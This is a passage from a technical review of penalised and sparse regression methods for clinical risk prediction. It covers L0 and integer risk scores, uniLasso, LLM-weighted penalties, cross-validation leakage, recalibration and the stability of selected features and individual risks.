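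Better algorithms are still appearing. *Relax and Follow* (2026) computes a path of L0 solutions, including for logistic regression. In its simulations with 1,000 features, adding a local search improved every method's results, which suggests that the algorithms often fail to find the best subset. The simulations also chose each model by how well it matched the true features, which are unknown for real patients. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) describes exact solvers for logistic regression as less mature than those for least squares.

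### Integer risk scores

An integer risk score is a sparse logistic regression whose coefficients must be whole numbers within a narrow range, such as −5 to 5, so a doctor can add up the score without a computer.

Rounding an ordinary model can spoil it. The heart attack model in the first section has coefficients of 0.7 per decade of age, −0.2 per 10 mmHg of blood pressure and 0.5 for a previous heart attack. Rounded to whole numbers, the blood pressure coefficient becomes zero and the feature disappears. RiskSLIM, which Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin published in 2019, searches the whole-number models directly. It minimises

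logistic loss + λ × (number of nonzero βⱼ), with every βⱼ a small whole number

FasterRisk, a 2022 successor, first finds good sparse models with ordinary coefficients, then tries multiplying the coefficients by different amounts before rounding. Multiplying the heart attack coefficients by 7 gives 4.9, −1.4 and 3.5. These round to 5, −1 and either 3 or 4, so blood pressure stays in the score, but with a weaker effect than before rounding.

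Newer methods change the objective used to fit the score. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) aims to rank patients as well as possible by maximising a substitute for the AUC that is easier to optimise. It also limits the number of questions instead of the number of coefficients, so age counts as one question even if the score gives different points for four age bands.

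*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) maximises net benefit, which counts the patients a model correctly flags and subtracts a weighted count of false alarms. The analyst must therefore decide in advance which risk thresholds matter. The paper proves that this optimisation problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Optimising the AUC instead does not improve calibration.

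In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) built risk scores with gradient boosting, which builds a model in small steps, each correcting the remaining errors. Unlike regression-based scores, these scores can capture nonlinear effects. Their predictions were competitive on 12 datasets. On average, they needed 60% fewer rules for classification than scores from AutoScore, an existing method, but only 16% fewer for predicting the time until an event.

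### A comparison on five health databases

*Comparing penalization methods for linear models on large observational health data* (Fridgeirsson, Williams and colleagues, 2024) tested seven penalties on five US databases of insurance claims and electronic health records. Each database contained between 180,000 and 3.1 million patients taking medication for major depression. The models predicted 21 outcomes in the year after diagnosis, including stroke, fractures and suicidal thoughts or suicide. The features were age, sex, and the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and observations recorded in the year before diagnosis.

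The researchers tuned BAR in two ways, which brought the number of methods to eight. Applying each method to 21 outcomes in five databases produced 840 models. They tested each model on held-out patients from its own database and then on the other four databases, for 3,360 external validations.

| Penalty | Place by AUC | Number of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | joint first | 245 (median) |
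| LASSO | joint first | 189 (median) |
| Ridge | third | 4,013 (average) |
| Adaptive LASSO and adaptive elastic net | behind ridge | slightly fewer than the standard versions |
| IHT and BAR | last | 13 and 17 (medians) |

The order was the same on the external databases. The best and worst methods differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points of AUC both internally and externally, or about three more correctly ranked pairs of patients in every 100. BAR and IHT had the best internal calibration, but the average error differed by only 0.001 between the best and worst methods. No method clearly led on external calibration.

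A model with 13 or 17 features is far easier to check than one with 189, and a clinic could enter its values by hand. Fridgeirsson and colleagues recommend the L0 approximations when a short model matters, and the LASSO or elastic net when software can compute the risk automatically. They do not claim to know whether 2.8 points would matter to patients, since that depends on what a doctor does with each prediction.

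The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The LASSO models used the λ that predicted best in cross-validation, which tends to keep too many features, while IHT and one version of BAR used a criterion that favours models with few features. The researchers did not test a LASSO limited to 17 features. The adaptive penalties may also have performed poorly because of how they were set up. The researchers suggest that the initial ridge regression estimates were biased and that a γ other than 1 might have worked better. Most of the features were yes-or-no codes, so the ranking may not apply to laboratory values or gene activity.

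### uniLasso

Chatterjee and colleagues designed uniLasso to give shorter models whose coefficients have the same signs as the features' separate associations with the outcome. Its name refers to univariate regressions, which use one feature at a time. For a continuous outcome, the method works as follows:

1. Regress the outcome on each feature separately, which gives a slope bⱼ for feature j.
2. Repeat each of these regressions with one patient left out, and use it to predict that patient's outcome. Doing this for every patient turns feature j into a column of predictions, fᵢⱼ.
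3. Fit a LASSO to these columns with no negative coefficients, by minimising (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ₀ − Σⱼ θⱼfᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ θⱼ, where every θⱼ ≥ 0.
4. Multiply the results to get the final coefficients, βⱼ = θⱼbⱼ.

Because θⱼ can't be negative, each final coefficient either has the same sign as its univariate slope or is zero. The penalty is also lighter for features with large slopes. Without the leave-one-out step, the method would be an adaptive LASSO with univariate weights and fixed signs.

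Using leave-one-out predictions removes many weak features. A regression line fitted without a patient tilts slightly away from that patient's outcome, which shifts the prediction for that patient in the wrong direction. This shift hardly matters for a strong feature. But if a feature's correlation with the outcome is weaker than about √(2/n), where n is the number of patients, its leave-one-out predictions are negatively correlated with the outcome, and the third step usually sets its coefficient to zero. With 300 patients, the cutoff is about 0.08.

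A simulation with 300 observations and 1,000 features shows how much each part of uniLasso contributes. On average, the LASSO kept 54 features and uniLasso kept 15, with similar prediction errors of 0.55 and 0.59. UniLasso kept 37 features without the leave-one-out step and 66 without the sign constraint. But 100 features affected the outcome in this simulation, so the features uniLasso selected were enough for prediction but left out, on average, at least 85 of the causes.

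In the cancer protein study described in the previous section, two of the LASSO's 12 markers had the opposite sign from their univariate coefficients. One went from 1.81 to −6.27, and the other from −0.34 to 6.25. A doctor would struggle to explain why a protein that is slightly more common in cancer patients lowers the predicted risk. But these two markers had the weakest univariate coefficients of the 12, so chance may have determined the signs of those coefficients.

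Richland and colleagues applied both methods to the UK Biobank, using 1,080,968 genetic variants from 336,442 people. In the table, accuracy is the share of variance explained for height and body mass index, and the AUC for the two diseases. The last column is the number of LASSO coefficients whose sign differs from that of the corresponding univariate coefficient.

| Trait | Variants, LASSO | Variants, uniLasso | Accuracy, LASSO | Accuracy, uniLasso | Sign changes in the LASSO |
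|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 55,038 | 34,256 | 0.713 | 0.707 | 6,698 (12%) |
| Body mass index | 33,076 | 18,833 | 0.119 | 0.103 | 103 (0.3%) |
| Coronary heart disease | 2,615 | 1,009 | 0.758 | 0.757 | 2 (0.08%) |
| Asthma | 5,556 | 3,030 | 0.619 | 0.620 | 2 (0.04%) |

The last two percentages come from the counts in the table because the paper reports both only as at most 0.01%. Sign changes were common only for height, so the guarantee of consistent signs would have made almost no difference for the two diseases. The shorter lists are the larger benefit, though 1,009 variants are still too many to read through. For body mass index, uniLasso explained about an eighth less variance than the LASSO. Of the variants that either method selected, both selected only 27% to 36%, depending on the trait.

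### When the joint effect has the opposite sign

uniLasso fails when a feature's true effect, with the other features held constant, is opposite to its univariate association. Flu vaccination, the example in the first section, can be such a feature. If its univariate association with flu is positive only because frail people get vaccinated more often, uniLasso can give it a positive coefficient or none, but never the correct negative one.

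Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate this with a feature x₁ of variance 1, a second feature x₂ equal to x₁ plus independent noise of variance 1, and true coefficients of 1 and −0.5. They describe the univariate slope of x₂ as positive, but with their numbers it is zero, because the covariance of x₂ with the outcome is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. Changing the second coefficient to −0.3 gives the positive slope they intended. The covariance is then 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4, and dividing it by the variance of x₂ gives a slope of 0.4 / 2 = 0.2.

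With the original numbers, the best model without x₂ leaves an extra variance of 0.25 unexplained, on top of the unavoidable noise variance of 0.25. This doubles the error, which matches the simulation, where uniLasso's test error was about twice the LASSO's.

Chatterjee and colleagues expect analysts to be able to detect such cases with cross-validation. To correct the problem, they suggest fitting an ordinary LASSO to whatever uniLasso left unexplained. In their example, this recovered x₂ but also selected some noise features. After this second fit, the signs of the final coefficients no longer have to match the univariate ones.

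uniLasso doesn't solve the problem of the inflammation marker either. As with the LASSO, the marker enters first and stays until λ reaches zero. The method's guarantee requires features outside the true set to have small univariate slopes, and the marker's is the largest. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani (2025), in *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling*, have since extended the approach to pairs of features whose effects depend on each other. On HIV drug-resistance data, their models were much smaller than those of competing methods and predicted about as well.

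### Penalties weighted by prior knowledge

The weights in an adaptive penalty can also come from outside the dataset. Richland and colleagues used univariate coefficients from FinnGen, a Finnish biobank with about 500,000 participants, to set the weights and signs for the British data. This gave the best accuracy for height, asthma and heart disease. It selected fewer variants than the LASSO for every trait except asthma (5,698, compared with 5,556 for the LASSO).

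Most diseases have no second biobank to draw on. Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Lasso*, asked a large language model for the weights instead. The prompt describes the task and lists the gene names, but contains no patient data. The model gives each gene a score vⱼ between 0.1 and 1, with low scores for genes that it considers predictive. The penalty is then

λ Σⱼ vⱼ^η |βⱼ|

Cross-validation selects η, which controls how strongly the scores affect the penalties. At η = 0, every weight is 1, which gives the ordinary LASSO. At η = 2, the penalty on a gene with a score of 0.1 is a hundredth of the penalty on a gene with a score of 1.

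Zhang and colleagues tested the method on lung cancer data and on an unpublished lymphoma dataset that the language models could not have memorised. The method made fewer classification errors than the LASSO with the same number of genes, particularly when the language model could look up genes in a medical database. The researchers also replaced the names of the 800 most relevant lymphoma genes with random strings. The language model generated false reasons for its scores, but the predictions were still about as accurate as the LASSO's. Selecting genes by the language model's scores alone did worse than selecting them at random.

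The method's cross-validation error is guaranteed to be no higher than the LASSO's, because η = 0 is always one of the options. The paper claims more broadly that the method never performs worse than the LASSO, but the guarantee doesn't extend to new patients or to the accuracy of the coefficients.

Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, simulated 1,000 features, 20 of which mattered, and varied the quality of the weights from random to perfect. With mediocre weights, the error in LLM-Lasso's coefficients was as much as 1.64 times the LASSO's. In one such setting with 100 observations, irrelevant features with the highest importance score entered the model 35.6% of the time, while relevant features with the lowest score never did. Partly correct weights may be more dangerous than useless ones, because cross-validation can fail to distinguish them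 from good ones.

Skinner and colleagues propose a Bayesian alternative, in which the language model's scores change the prior probability that each feature belongs in the model. The method gives a prior probability of one half to ignoring the scores, so random weights did almost no harm in the simulations. They also predicted kidney injury after heart surgery in five groups of 163 to 265 patients, with more than 1,000 features. The scores reduced the squared error of a standard Bayesian method by an average of 5%. But a different Bayesian method without a language model did even better in four of the five groups, so the choice of method mattered more than the scores.

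With the scores, the standard method also selected blood transfusion during surgery, a known predictor of kidney injury that it had missed without them. This is weak evidence that the data support the feature, because the language model was probably trained on the literature that reports the link. A penalty that favours well-known features tends to confirm what researchers already believe.

Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, fit many models that rely on the scores to different degrees, including some that ignore them, and average the models with weights based on their performance on held-out data. They now guarantee only that the result is no worse than the best such average "up to statistical error". But the average can mix linear models with decision trees, so it no longer gives the doctor one short list of coefficients.

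### Matching the penalty to the aim

| Aim | Penalty | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rank patients as well as possible, with software computing the risk | LASSO or elastic net | Often hundreds of features |
| Keep correlated features together | Elastic net | A longer list, which may include irrelevant features |
| Shrink strong effects less | Adaptive LASSO | Needs good first estimates |
| Select whole pathways | Overlapping-group LASSO | Can miss a single important gene, and depends on the database |
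| Use many rare diagnosis codes | Tree-LASSO | May remove very little |
| Use 10 to 20 features | BAR or IHT | AUC about 3 points lower in the five-database comparison |
| Let a doctor add up the score by hand | Integer risk score | Coarse effects and difficult computation |
| Get a shorter list with signs that match the univariate ones | uniLasso | Misses effects that reverse when other features are held constant |
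| Learn from few patients when the features are well studied | Penalty weighted by prior knowledge | Mediocre weights can do worse than none |

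## Fitting and tuning the model on clinical data

With any penalty, the selected variables and the predicted risks also depend on how the analyst prepares the data, sets λ and tests the result.

### Patients, outcome and time window

The analyst first decides which people the model is for, which outcome it should predict, and over what period. Huang, Tutino and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of clinical and proteomic risk factors enhances prognostic modelling*, used the UK Biobank to predict complications of type 2 diabetes from proteins in the blood. They included 917 people of European ancestry who had diabetes but no vascular disease when they gave the blood sample. The outcome was the time until the first diagnosis code for a complication. One model predicted damage to large blood vessels, such as heart disease and stroke, and another predicted damage to small ones, such as kidney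 and eye disease. Over about ten years, 241 people had a large-vessel complication and 297 had a small-vessel one. Follow-up ended in December 2019 because the pandemic's disruption of access to care would have distorted later records.

The definition of the outcome can change which features the LASSO selects. Huang and colleagues counted some liver diseases as small-vessel complications, which earlier models often left out. A protein that rises with liver damage could therefore enter their model but not one limited to kidneys, eyes and nerves. The analyst must also exclude anything recorded after the time of prediction. For example, a prescription for heart failure predicts the disease very well, but only because a doctor has already diagnosed it.

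### Units and coding

The L1 penalty depends on each feature's units, so changing the units can change which features the LASSO selects. With uncorrelated features and a continuous outcome, the LASSO keeps a feature if its standard deviation times its effect (the change in the outcome per standard deviation of the feature) is greater than λ. Suppose λ is 0.5, age has an effect of 0.3, and creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, has an effect of 0.8. The LASSO then keeps age if its standard deviation is above about 1.67 in the chosen units, and creatinine if its standard deviation is above about 0.63.

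| Feature and unit | Standard deviation | Effect | Product | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 | yes |
| Age in decades | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | no |
| Creatinine in µmol/L | 17.7 | 0.8 | 14.2 | yes |
| Creatinine in mg/dL | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | no |

If an analyst enters age in years and creatinine in mg/dL, the LASSO selects only age, although creatinine has the stronger effect. If the analyst standardises both variables first, the LASSO compares their effects (0.3 for age and 0.8 for creatinine) directly with λ and keeps only creatinine.

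Standardising still puts rare diagnoses at a disadvantage. A yes-or-no feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 if half the patients have the diagnosis, and 0.1 if 1% do. If both diagnoses raise the outcome by the same amount, the rare one's standardised effect is a fifth as large, and the LASSO drops it first. For features with several categories, the selected set can also depend on which category is the reference group. If never-smokers are the reference, the penalty pulls the coefficients of current and former smokers towards zero, which moves their predictions closer to those for never-smokers.

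### Leaving clinical variables unpenalised

Doctors already know that age and kidney function matter in diabetes, so an analyst may not want to risk the LASSO dropping them. A weighted penalty, like the adaptive LASSO's, can keep them in the model. Huang and colleagues set the weight to 0 for 17 clinical variables and to 1 for each of 2,130 proteins, so the clinical variables always stay in and a protein enters only if it improves the prediction. With equal weights, a protein that closely follows kidney function could have replaced creatinine, and the result would not have shown whether the protein test was worth adding.

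They repeated the selection on 100 random subsamples and kept the proteins that the LASSO selected in at least 20% of them. This left 37 proteins for large-vessel complications and nine for small-vessel ones. Adding these proteins to the clinical variables raised the C-index, a version of the AUC for time-to-event data, from 0.60 to 0.72 for large-vessel complications and from 0.62 to 0.67 for small-vessel ones.

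The improvement may be smaller in new patients. Huang and colleagues selected the proteins using all 917 people, then used resampling to correct only the final models for overfitting, so the correction does not cover the selection. The final large-vessel model also has 54 coefficients, although they had calculated that their data could support about 30 to 40. They tested the models on 116 Europeans with more varied genetic ancestry, whom they had left out of training. In this group, the proteins increased the C-index by 0.060 for large vessels (95% interval −0.057 to 0.167) and by 0.114 for small vessels (95% interval 0.040 to 0.188).

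Unpenalised coefficients can overfit, as in ordinary regression. *Think before you shrink* (2023) tests a compromise for ridge regression that gives a treatment variable its own penalty. In a simulation where this second penalty was unnecessary because all effects were the same size, adding it made almost no difference to accuracy.

### Choosing λ by cross-validation

1. Divide the patients at random into ten groups, called folds, with about the same share of events in each.
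2. Leave out one fold. Standardise the features and fit the LASSO to the other nine, at every λ on the path.
3. Measure each model's prediction error on the fold left out.
4. Do the same for the other folds. For each λ, calculate the average error and its standard error.
5. Choose λ and refit the model to all the patients.

Analysts usually choose either the λ with the lowest average error or the largest λ whose error is within one standard error of that minimum. In the fictitious results below, the lowest error is 0.400 and its standard error is 0.010, so the one-standard-error rule selects the largest λ with an error of at most 0.410.

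| λ | Average error | Features selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.415 | 48 |
| 0.02 | 0.400 (lowest) | 30 |
| 0.04 | 0.406 | 14 |
| 0.06 | 0.409 (within one standard error) | 8 |
| 0.08 | 0.421 | 4 |

The rule chooses 0.06 and keeps eight features instead of 30. According to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022), Leo Breiman and colleagues used it in 1984 to simplify decision trees. In a simulation in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), it selected models half the size of those with the lowest error. It also gave a notably shorter model with a similar prediction error in an example in *A Survey of Tuning Parameter Selection for High-dimensional Regression* (2019).

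The one-standard-error rule chooses a larger λ, which suits an analyst who wants a short list of features, but it does not limit the number of false features on that list. The cutoff depends on the standard error, which is large when there are few patients, so the rule may drop features that matter. The extra shrinkage also moves the predicted risks closer to the average.

### Repeating the selection in every fold

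Cross-validation gives a valid estimate of performance only if it repeats every step that used the outcomes. A common mistake is to select features using all the patients and then cross-validate only the final model. The data from patients in each left-out fold have then already influenced which features were selected.

Selecting features on all the patients before cross-validating can make noise look predictive. Suppose there are 60 patients, half of whom had the outcome, and 10,000 features that are pure noise. By chance, about 15 features will have a correlation with the outcome above 0.4 or below −0.4. An analyst selects these 15 and sums them, subtracting those with negative correlations. Even if each correlation is only 0.4 in size, so that each feature alone has an AUC of about 0.73, the sum has an AUC of about 0.99. Its AUC on new patients would be 0.5, but cross-validating the sum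 would still give a value close to 0.99, because leaving out six patients at a time will hardly ever reverse the sign of a correlation.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give a teaching example with the same numbers of patients and features. Selecting features before splitting the data into folds gives 93.3% accuracy, while repeating the selection within each fold gives 51.7%, about the same as guessing.

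The correct procedure, nested cross-validation, uses two loops. The outer loop sets aside one fold for testing. On the remaining patients, the analyst standardises and selects the features and chooses λ with an inner cross-validation, then predicts the outcomes in the test fold. The inner loop is necessary because λ is also fitted to the data. In simulations, *Improving the Robustness of Variable Selection and Predictive Performance* found that the AUC from the cross-validation used to choose λ was too high, especially with few patients or weak effects.

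The size of the error varies across real datasets. *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* (Demircioğlu, 2021) compared selecting features before cross-validation with selecting them within it, on ten datasets of measurements from medical images. Selecting first raised the best AUC on every dataset, by 0.02 to 0.15. On a prostate cancer dataset with 100 samples and 7,105 features, the AUC rose from 0.85 to 1.0. The inflation tended to be larger when there were fewer patients per feature, and the LASSO was among the selection methods with the most inflation.

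Other datasets show much less inflation. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports an average inflation of 0.018 across 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten samples. In *Smoking-Stratified Signal Decomposition and Feature Selection for Never-Smoker Cancer Classification*, selecting a panel of 19 metabolites within each fold reduced the AUC only from 0.910 to 0.901. But an analyst can't know the size of the error without running the correct version of the analysis.

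All records from one patient must also stay in the same fold. In another of Baygin and colleagues' teaching examples, 30 people each contribute 20 segments of a brain recording. Accuracy is 97% when segments from the same person appear in both the training and test data, but 71% when the model is tested only on people who are not in the training data.

### Recalibrating the risks

If validation shows that a model ranks patients well but its risks are too extreme, the analyst can correct the risks without changing the selected set:

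new sum = a + S × old sum

The logistic function converts the sum into a risk, and S is the calibration slope. The analyst sets a so that the average predicted risk matches the observed frequency. The heart attack model in the first section had a slope of 0.72. If a is −0.73, a predicted risk of 7% stays the same, while 50% falls to 33% and 2% rises to 2.8%. This adjustment does not change the AUC.

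The analyst can estimate the slope on new patients or by bootstrapping. Each bootstrap sample is the same size as the original dataset and is drawn from it at random, with replacement. The analyst refits the model to each of about 200 such samples, measures each refitted model's slope on the original patients and averages the results.

Setting some patients aside for recalibration can do more harm than good. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) fitted a random forest to 452 heart attack patients and recalibrated it on another 300. When they repeated this process on bootstrap samples, a patient's predicted risk differed from the original prediction by an average of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points when they fitted the forest to all 752 patients and did not recalibrate it.

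### Shrinkage in small samples

Researchers often recommend penalties for small datasets, where overfitting is worst. Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues tested this advice in 60 simulated scenarios in *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance* (2020). In each scenario, they fitted models to 1,000 random samples and checked the models on a million simulated patients. The methods included the LASSO, the adaptive LASSO, ridge regression and ordinary logistic regression.

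On average, shrinkage brought the calibration slope closer to 1, although ridge tended to shrink too much, as did the LASSO to a lesser extent. But slopes from shrinkage methods usually varied more from sample to sample than those from ordinary regression, especially with few events per candidate feature. When features were uncorrelated and samples were small, the LASSO's slopes were often further from 1 overall than those from ordinary regression.

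The amount of shrinkage also tended to be lowest in the samples that needed it most. A simple formula, which multiplies all the coefficients by the same factor, helps to explain why:

factor = (χ² − k) / χ²

Here k is the number of candidate coefficients and χ² measures how much the features improve the model's fit. With ten candidates, the shrinkage factor is 0.6 when χ² is 25 and 0.8 when χ² is 50. If chance exaggerates the effects in a sample, the coefficients are too large and need more shrinkage, but χ² is also higher, so the formula shrinks them less. The LASSO had a milder form of this problem.

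In the scenarios with noise features, the LASSO selected those features more often as the number of events grew, while the adaptive LASSO did not. This fits the conflict described in the second section, since Van Calster and colleagues chose λ for prediction.

In *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021) studied the choice of λ by simulating 500 datasets at each of ten sample sizes, from 100 to 1,000 patients, with five true features and 15 noise features. In smaller samples, the chosen λ varied more, and the models' performance varied more with it. With the smallest samples, the calibration slopes of some methods ranged from about 0 to 5. With large samples, they were mostly between about 0.8 and 1.2, and the choice of method hardly mattered.

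Better tuning can remove only some of this variation. For ridge regression, Riley and colleagues got a more stable λ by taking the median over 200 bootstrap samples. Using ten folds instead of five made almost no difference. But *To tune or not to tune* (2021) found that the best λ for ridge would vary substantially between small samples even if the analyst knew every patient's true risk.

Both groups therefore advise against relying on a penalty to make up for too few patients. Riley and colleagues recommend a sample large enough that the coefficients need to shrink by no more than 10%. Van Calster and colleagues suggest dropping candidate features in advance or, if the sample is too small, not building a model at all. These recommendations suit a clinical model with 20 candidate features better than a gene study with 20,000. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* notes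 that the recent sample-size guidelines are not designed for selecting among so many features, and that researchers hardly ever use the methods designed for that task.

### Unstable risks for individual patients

A model can have a good AUC and predict the right average risk, yet a patient's predicted risk could have been very different if the model had been fitted to another sample. Riley and Collins simulated one true feature and ten noise features, and fitted a LASSO model to each of 1,000 samples of 100 patients. For a person with a true risk of about 50%, the predictions ranged from 14% to 85%. Even with samples of 5,000 patients, predictions for such a person varied by about ten percentage points in either direction.

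Researchers with only one dataset can estimate this instability by bootstrapping. They repeat the whole model-building procedure, including the choice of λ, on at least 200 bootstrap samples, and compare each patient's predictions from these models with the original model's prediction. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) did this with data from GUSTO-I, the heart attack trial used in the first section. They fitted a LASSO model with eight candidate features to all 40,830 patients and then to a random sample of 500.

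| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Features selected | all 8 | all 8 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Range of bootstrap predictions for a patient with an original risk of 20% | 15% to 25% | about 0% to 80% |

Both models selected the same features, and the smaller study had the slightly higher AUC, so a doctor could not have detected the unstable risks from either the feature list or the AUC. The selected set may also change from sample to sample while the risks stay the same, as with the duplicated blood test from the second section. Researchers therefore need to check the stability of the selected set and of the individual risks separately.

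The LASSO can reduce this instability when many candidate predictors are noise. Riley and Collins added 20 noise features to seven real ones in a sample of 752 patients, 53 of whom died. For patients with an original risk of 30%, the bootstrap predictions ranged from about 5% to 70% with ordinary regression and from 10% to 60% with the LASSO. Whether such a range matters depends on the decision. If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 5%, for example, they would treat a patient at either end of the LASSO's range. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that gave every patient the average risk would be very stable but wouldn't separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

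### Training a network to give stable risks

Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, built the bootstrap into the training of a neural network. They first trained 200 networks on bootstrap samples. They then trained a final network on the original data, with a penalty on the average distance between the logarithms of its predictions and those of the bootstrap networks:

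prediction error + λ × average |log(bootstrap prediction) − log(prediction)|

Unlike an L1 penalty, this penalty acts on the predictions and removes no features. Besides GUSTO-I, the data came from the Framingham study of heart disease (4,434 people) and the SUPPORT study of seriously ill hospital patients (9,103 people). The table shows the average distance between a network's predicted risks and the median of the bootstrap networks' predictions, and the share of patients whose prediction was significantly far from that median.

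| Dataset | Distance, ordinary network | Distance, penalised network | Far from median, ordinary | Far from median, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUSTO-I | 0.059 | 0.019 | 87% | 14% |
| Framingham | 0.088 | 0.057 | 55% | 21% |
| SUPPORT | 0.092 | 0.071 | 58% | 40% |

The AUC hardly changed. Each feature's contribution to the predictions was also mostly similar in the two networks, with correlations of 0.86 for GUSTO-I and 0.92 for Framingham, but only 0.53 for SUPPORT. (The paper's abstract gives 0.89 and 0.97 for the first two.) The averaged predictions of all 200 bootstrap networks were even more stable. But those networks used the features differently. In the Framingham data, the two blood pressure measurements were the most important features in some networks and near the bottom in others.

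These results are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because the test measures how well the network matches the bootstrap predictions, which is what the penalty trains it to do. A direct test would retrain the penalised network on many new samples and compare each patient's risks. If the ordinary networks differed from the bootstrap networks only by chance, about 5% of their predictions should have been significantly far from the median. In a simulated dataset, 6% were, but in the real data 55% to 87% were, which suggests a systematic difference between the networks. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing that difference rather than from making the risks less dependent on the sample.

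## Testing whether the same features are selected again

The list of features from a single LASSO fit doesn't show how much the selection depends on the particular patients in the study. Researchers check this by refitting the model to several hundred bootstrap samples and recording which features it keeps each time. A feature's selection frequency is the share of refits in which the model keeps it.

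### Selection frequencies in recent clinical models

In *A nomogram for predicting the risk of persistent coronary artery aneurysms*, Shang, Su and colleagues (2026) studied 135 children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, who had developed aneurysms, or bulges, in the arteries of the heart. After 90 days, 80 of the children still had them. To predict which aneurysms would persist, the researchers ran the LASSO on 1,000 bootstrap samples with 53 candidate features.

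| Feature | Selection frequency |
|---|---|
| Largest artery width, adjusted for body size | 100% |
| Age under 12 months | 97.9% |
| Total bile acid | 90.0% |
| Lipase | 87.2% |
| Delayed treatment | 83.0% |
| Fibrinogen | 79.7% |
| White blood cell count | 50.5% |
| Age in months | 14.8% |
| Total bilirubin | 0.7% |

They then compared three models, using the features selected in 100%, at least 90% and at least 80% of refits. The AUCs were 0.893, 0.933 and 0.938, and they chose the second model, which has three features. They lowered all three AUCs by 0.031 to correct for overfitting, although a model with five features normally overfits more than a model with one. Total bile acid reached the 90% cutoff with exactly 900 selections, so one fewer would have excluded it. The paper still discusses at length how bile acids might affect the healing of arteries.

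A feature with a low selection frequency may still be relevant. Age in months was selected again in only 14.8% of refits, probably because age under 12 months contains much of the same information and was selected instead.

Frequencies also depend on how many features each refit keeps. *LASSO regression-based machine learning model for differentiating spinal tuberculosis, pyogenic spondylitis* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to distinguish three spinal diseases in 481 patients. Over 1,000 refits, the LASSO kept between 13 and all 50 of the candidate features, averaging 25. Picking 25 features at random each time would give every feature a frequency of about 50%, so a frequency of 60% would mean little here. The researchers compared the 10, 12 and 15 most frequently selected features and chose the top 12. In the validation group, the AUC was 0.84 for tuberculosis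 and 0.90 for the non-infectious disease, but only 0.68 for pyogenic spondylitis.

Both studies used the λ with the lowest cross-validation error, which tends to keep too many features. The bootstrap may make this worse because it often draws the same patient more than once. Copies of one patient can then end up in both the training folds and the held-out fold, which favours a smaller λ.

Other recent models vary widely:

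- In *A nomogram incorporating nutritional risk for predicting 31-day unplanned readmission*, a model for people with type 2 diabetes, all six selected features had frequencies between 92.7% and 99.8%. The researchers had chosen λ by the one-standard-error rule.
- *Risk prediction for 12-month post-prostatectomy urinary incontinence to support survivorship care* reports a model with eight features. Four came back in all 1,000 refits, and the other four in 65% to 82%.
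- Liang, Campbell and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Renal Cell Carcinoma Texture Analysis With the KiTS23 Dataset*, used six measurements from scans to classify kidney tumours. The most stable of the six came back in only 111 of 200 refits.

### A stability score corrected for chance

A table of frequencies doesn't summarize in one number how similar the refits are. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 existing measures of this similarity and proved that none had all the properties they considered essential. Several could not handle lists of different lengths, which the LASSO produces. Others gave higher scores to longer lists even when selection was random. For example, two random lists of nine features out of ten always share at least eight.

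Their own measure compares how much each feature's selection varies with how much it would vary by chance:

stability = 1 − [(1/d) Σ s²] / [(k/d)(1 − k/d)]

Here d is the number of candidate features, k is the average number selected per refit, and the sum runs over all candidates. For a feature with selection frequency p in M refits, the variance is s² = p(1 − p) × M/(M − 1). It is zero if the refits always or never select the feature, and largest if they select it half the time. The denominator is the average variance expected if each refit selected its features at random.

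Suppose a LASSO chooses from ten candidates and selects three in each of four refits. The four lists are ABC, ABC, ABD and ADE.

| Feature | Times selected | p | s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| D | 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| E | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Other five | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The variances add up to 1.17, so their average over ten candidates is 0.117. Random selection would give 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The stability is 1 − 0.117/0.21, or about 0.44.

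The same number follows from the overlap between lists. Pairs of these refits share 1.83 features on average, while two random lists of three would share 0.9 and identical lists would share 3. The observed overlap is therefore 44% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With 1,000 candidates, random lists would share almost nothing, and the same four refits would score 0.61.

The score is 1 when all the lists are identical and about 0 when the selection is random. Nogueira and colleagues rate values below 0.40 as poor and above 0.75 as excellent, using a scale from studies of how well doctors agree on diagnoses. They also provide a confidence interval, which narrows with more refits, although more refits can't make up for having few patients.

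Applying the formula to the Kawasaki study's full table of frequencies gives a stability of 0.27, which is poor on this scale. On average, a refit selected about 20 of the 53 features. Two refits shared about 11 features, while two random lists of that length would share about seven. Only the three features in the final model were selected consistently across refits.

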